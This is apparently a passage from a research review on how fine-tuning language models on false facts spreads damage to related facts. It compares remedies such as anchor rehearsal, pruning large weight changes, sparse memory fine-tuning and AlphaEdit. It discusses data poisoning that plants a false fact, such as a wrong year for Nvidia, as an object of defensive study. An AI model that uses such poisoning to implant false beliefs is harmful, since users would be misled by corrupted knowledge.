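The most relevant test in language models is the popularity anchoring of Zhang and colleagues. While the model learns a false fact, a penalty keeps its answers to a small set of other questions, the anchors, close to what they were before:

*L* = *L*_new + λ Σ *D*(*P*_before, *P*_now)

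*L*_new is the ordinary loss on the training questions, *D* measures how far the model's probabilities for an anchor question have moved, and λ is 0.1. Like pseudorehearsal, the method preserves the model's own outputs and doesn't need a list of correct answers.

They compared 100 anchors with popular answers, 100 with rare answers and 100 chosen at random from facts that weren't among the most popular. None of the anchors was connected to the facts near the target. These are the flip rates in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model:

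| Anchors | One link from the false fact | Five links away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| Random | 82.0% | 71.9% | 74.7% |
| Rare answers | 92.5% | 65.2% | 71.6% |
| Popular answers | 81.1% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Popular anchors raised the share of facts that survived from about 20% to 32%. That supports the fifth prediction, but the model still lost more than two thirds of the facts it had known. As few as five anchors gave some protection. The anchors were far from the target but still protected its neighbours, which suggests that part of the damage came from a disturbance shared by many questions, such as a general pull towards the false answer.

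Zhang and colleagues also tried similar anchors, chosen because their wording was close in meaning to the questions about the false facts. They tested these on two public benchmarks, with 100 false facts at once:

| Model and benchmark | No anchors | Popular | Similar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CounterFact | 89.9% | 72.1% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Gemma, CounterFact | 76.5% | 55.7% | 77.7% | 68.5% |
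| Qwen, MQuAKE-CF | 89.7% | 41.4% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| Gemma, MQuAKE-CF | 9.3% | 6.2% | 8.2% | 35.1% |

Popular anchors did best in all four cases, and similar anchors did worse than random ones in three. McClelland and colleagues recommended rehearsing the most similar items because those are the ones at risk. The test facts here shared no entities with the false ones, so these results don't show whether rehearsing similar items protects them. The experiments on the fact graph, which could have tested close neighbours, didn't include similar anchors.

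In the last row of the table, random anchors raised Gemma's flip rate from 9.3% to 35.1%, even though they were meant to preserve old answers. Each benchmark supplied only one batch of false facts, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

#### When an anchor helps

The one-matrix memory shows how the choice of anchor could matter. Suppose that training teaches the false fact while holding one anchor's answer fixed. Let *a* be the anchor's overlap with the target, *b* its overlap with a neighbouring fact, and *c* the overlap between the target and that neighbour. The neighbour then moves this far towards the false answer:

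(*c* − *ab*) / (1 − *a*²)

A neighbour that shares the target's old answer flips if it moves more than 0.5. If *c* is 0.6, the results are:

| Anchor's overlap with the target | Anchor's overlap with the neighbour | How far the neighbour moves | Does it flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.375 | No |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.94 | Yes |

An anchor that doesn't overlap with the target does nothing, because learning the false fact doesn't disturb it, so there is nothing to correct. An anchor that overlaps with both the target and the neighbour protects the neighbour. An anchor that overlaps with only the target (the last row) makes the neighbour move further than it would without an anchor. To teach the false answer without moving the anchor, training has to rely more on the part of the target's key that the anchor doesn't share, and that part overlaps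 with the neighbour. Rehearsal can therefore shift damage from one fact to another. Whether this happened with Gemma's random anchors is unknown, because nobody measured their overlaps.

By the same calculation, adding clean text is a limited test of interleaving. Peng and colleagues mixed unrelated clean text into their poisoned data to see whether it protected the target. A model could resist the false year for Nvidia because it saw that year less often relative to everything else. That resistance wouldn't show whether the clean text would protect AMD once the model had learned the false year. Testing that would require clean text that includes facts overlapping with both companies.

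Training on unrelated questions may do little to protect the facts closest to the target. In the fact-graph study, the training data included 500 such questions for each false fact, yet without anchors the Qwen model lost nearly all of those closest facts. The study had no run without the unrelated questions, so they may have prevented even worse damage.

### Keeping new changes away from old facts

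Many early remedies tried to reduce overlap directly, with mixed results. Robins notes that French's sharpening technique didn't prevent the initial loss of old items and only made them quicker to relearn. French later found that very sparse patterns could sometimes increase forgetting. A newer technique therefore kept many units active but pushed each pattern away from the one before it.

Sun and colleagues developed two ways to reduce priming in language models, the tendency of a newly learned word to appear in unrelated answers. The first, which they call stepping stones, rewrites a surprising text so that intermediate ideas lead up to the surprising word and make it less improbable when the model reaches it. On 48 texts that had caused especially strong priming, this method reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the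 original texts. In PaLM-2, simple rewording and adding the text's logical consequences both reduced priming less.

This is good evidence for the role of error, because the priming fell when the word became less surprising and the content stayed the same. It doesn't test overlap, however. The method also requires control over the training text, so a developer can use it to rewrite an update but not a false claim that nobody has noticed.

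The other method discards the largest 8% of the changes to the weights and keeps the rest. In PaLM-2 this reduced priming by a median of 96%, while the model still learned the new text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. Gemma and Llama showed similar benefits. Discarding only the largest 4% had a mild effect. Keeping only the largest 15% preserved both the learning and the priming, so the largest changes were enough for the model to learn the text but weren't necessary.

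Sun and colleagues describe the mechanism as puzzling. Overlap is one possible explanation. In the one-matrix memory, suppose the target's key is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a neighbour's is (0.8, 0, 0.6). The keys overlap by 0.64, entirely because of the first input, and training also makes its largest changes to the weights from that input. If training can change only the weights from the other two inputs, it can still teach the false answer, and the neighbour's answer doesn't change. This would explain the results if the largest changes in a language model fall mostly on widely shared weights. The study didn't test that, or measure whether less priming meant fewer lost facts.

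Lin and colleagues' sparse memory fine-tuning avoids shared weights more deliberately, and it caused far less forgetting than LoRA or full fine-tuning. It updates only the memory slots that the model uses heavily for the new text and rarely for other text. It worked less well when they chose the slots without considering other text.

But related facts may share a slot that ordinary text rarely uses. A slot for graphics chips, for example, might be inactive in almost every document and still be active for both Nvidia and AMD. Protecting general knowledge could then leave the most closely related facts vulnerable, and a test on general questions wouldn't reveal the damage. The new facts in the experiment were also true, so it doesn't show how well the method limits the damage from a false one.

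AlphaEdit, an editing method that Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2024, goes further and tries to rule out interference with a chosen set of facts. Let the columns of *K*₀ be the keys to protect, and let Δ be the planned change to the weights. The method multiplies Δ by a matrix *P* that removes every direction used by those keys, so that

(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

The outputs for the protected keys stay exactly the same. In the original worked example, Nvidia had the key (1, 0) and its neighbour had (0.6, 0.8). Removing the neighbour's direction from Nvidia's key leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to the neighbour's key. Training along this direction can change Nvidia's year to 1990 without changing the neighbour's output. But the total change in the weights is 25% larger than it would be without this protection, so it could do more harm to facts outside the protected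 set.

Rehearsal leads to the same final weights if the one-matrix memory is trained on the false fact and the protected fact together until both answers are exact. In a real model, neither method can protect everything perfectly. The model stores many more facts than a key has numbers, so ordinary text may use every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit treats the directions that the protected keys barely use as free to change, but a rare neighbouring fact may depend on one of them.

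The idea has an early precedent in Chris Kortge's 1990 proposal to train a network mainly on what was new in each pattern, measured by the difference between the pattern and the network's attempt to reproduce it. Robins reports that this prevented catastrophic forgetting, but it worked only for networks that learn to reproduce their inputs.

### When does a successful remedy count as evidence?

A remedy can reduce the damage for reasons that have little to do with overlap, most simply because the model has learned less of the false fact. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether their models held the false facts as firmly with anchors as without them. If anchoring left a false answer only slightly more likely than the true one, it could have reduced the flip rate just by weakening the training. Sun and colleagues and Lin and colleagues checked that their models still learned the new material,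 but they didn't test the neighbours of a false fact.

Anchors could also help if poisoning trains the model to answer every question the same way. Any varied set of questions would counteract this, whether or not it overlapped with the facts at risk. A penalty could also help by keeping all the weights closer to their starting values, which would reduce general degradation as well as interference.

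A better test would vary the overlap and keep everything else the same. Researchers could measure how strongly candidate anchors overlap with the target and with each neighbouring fact, at the weights that training will change. They would then train copies of the model with different anchors, matched in number, popularity and format, until every copy gave the false answer the same probability. Anchors that overlap with both the target and a neighbour should protect that neighbour best. Anchors that overlap only with the target should help less and might even increase the damage. A weaker habit or smaller weight changes would not easily explain increased damage.
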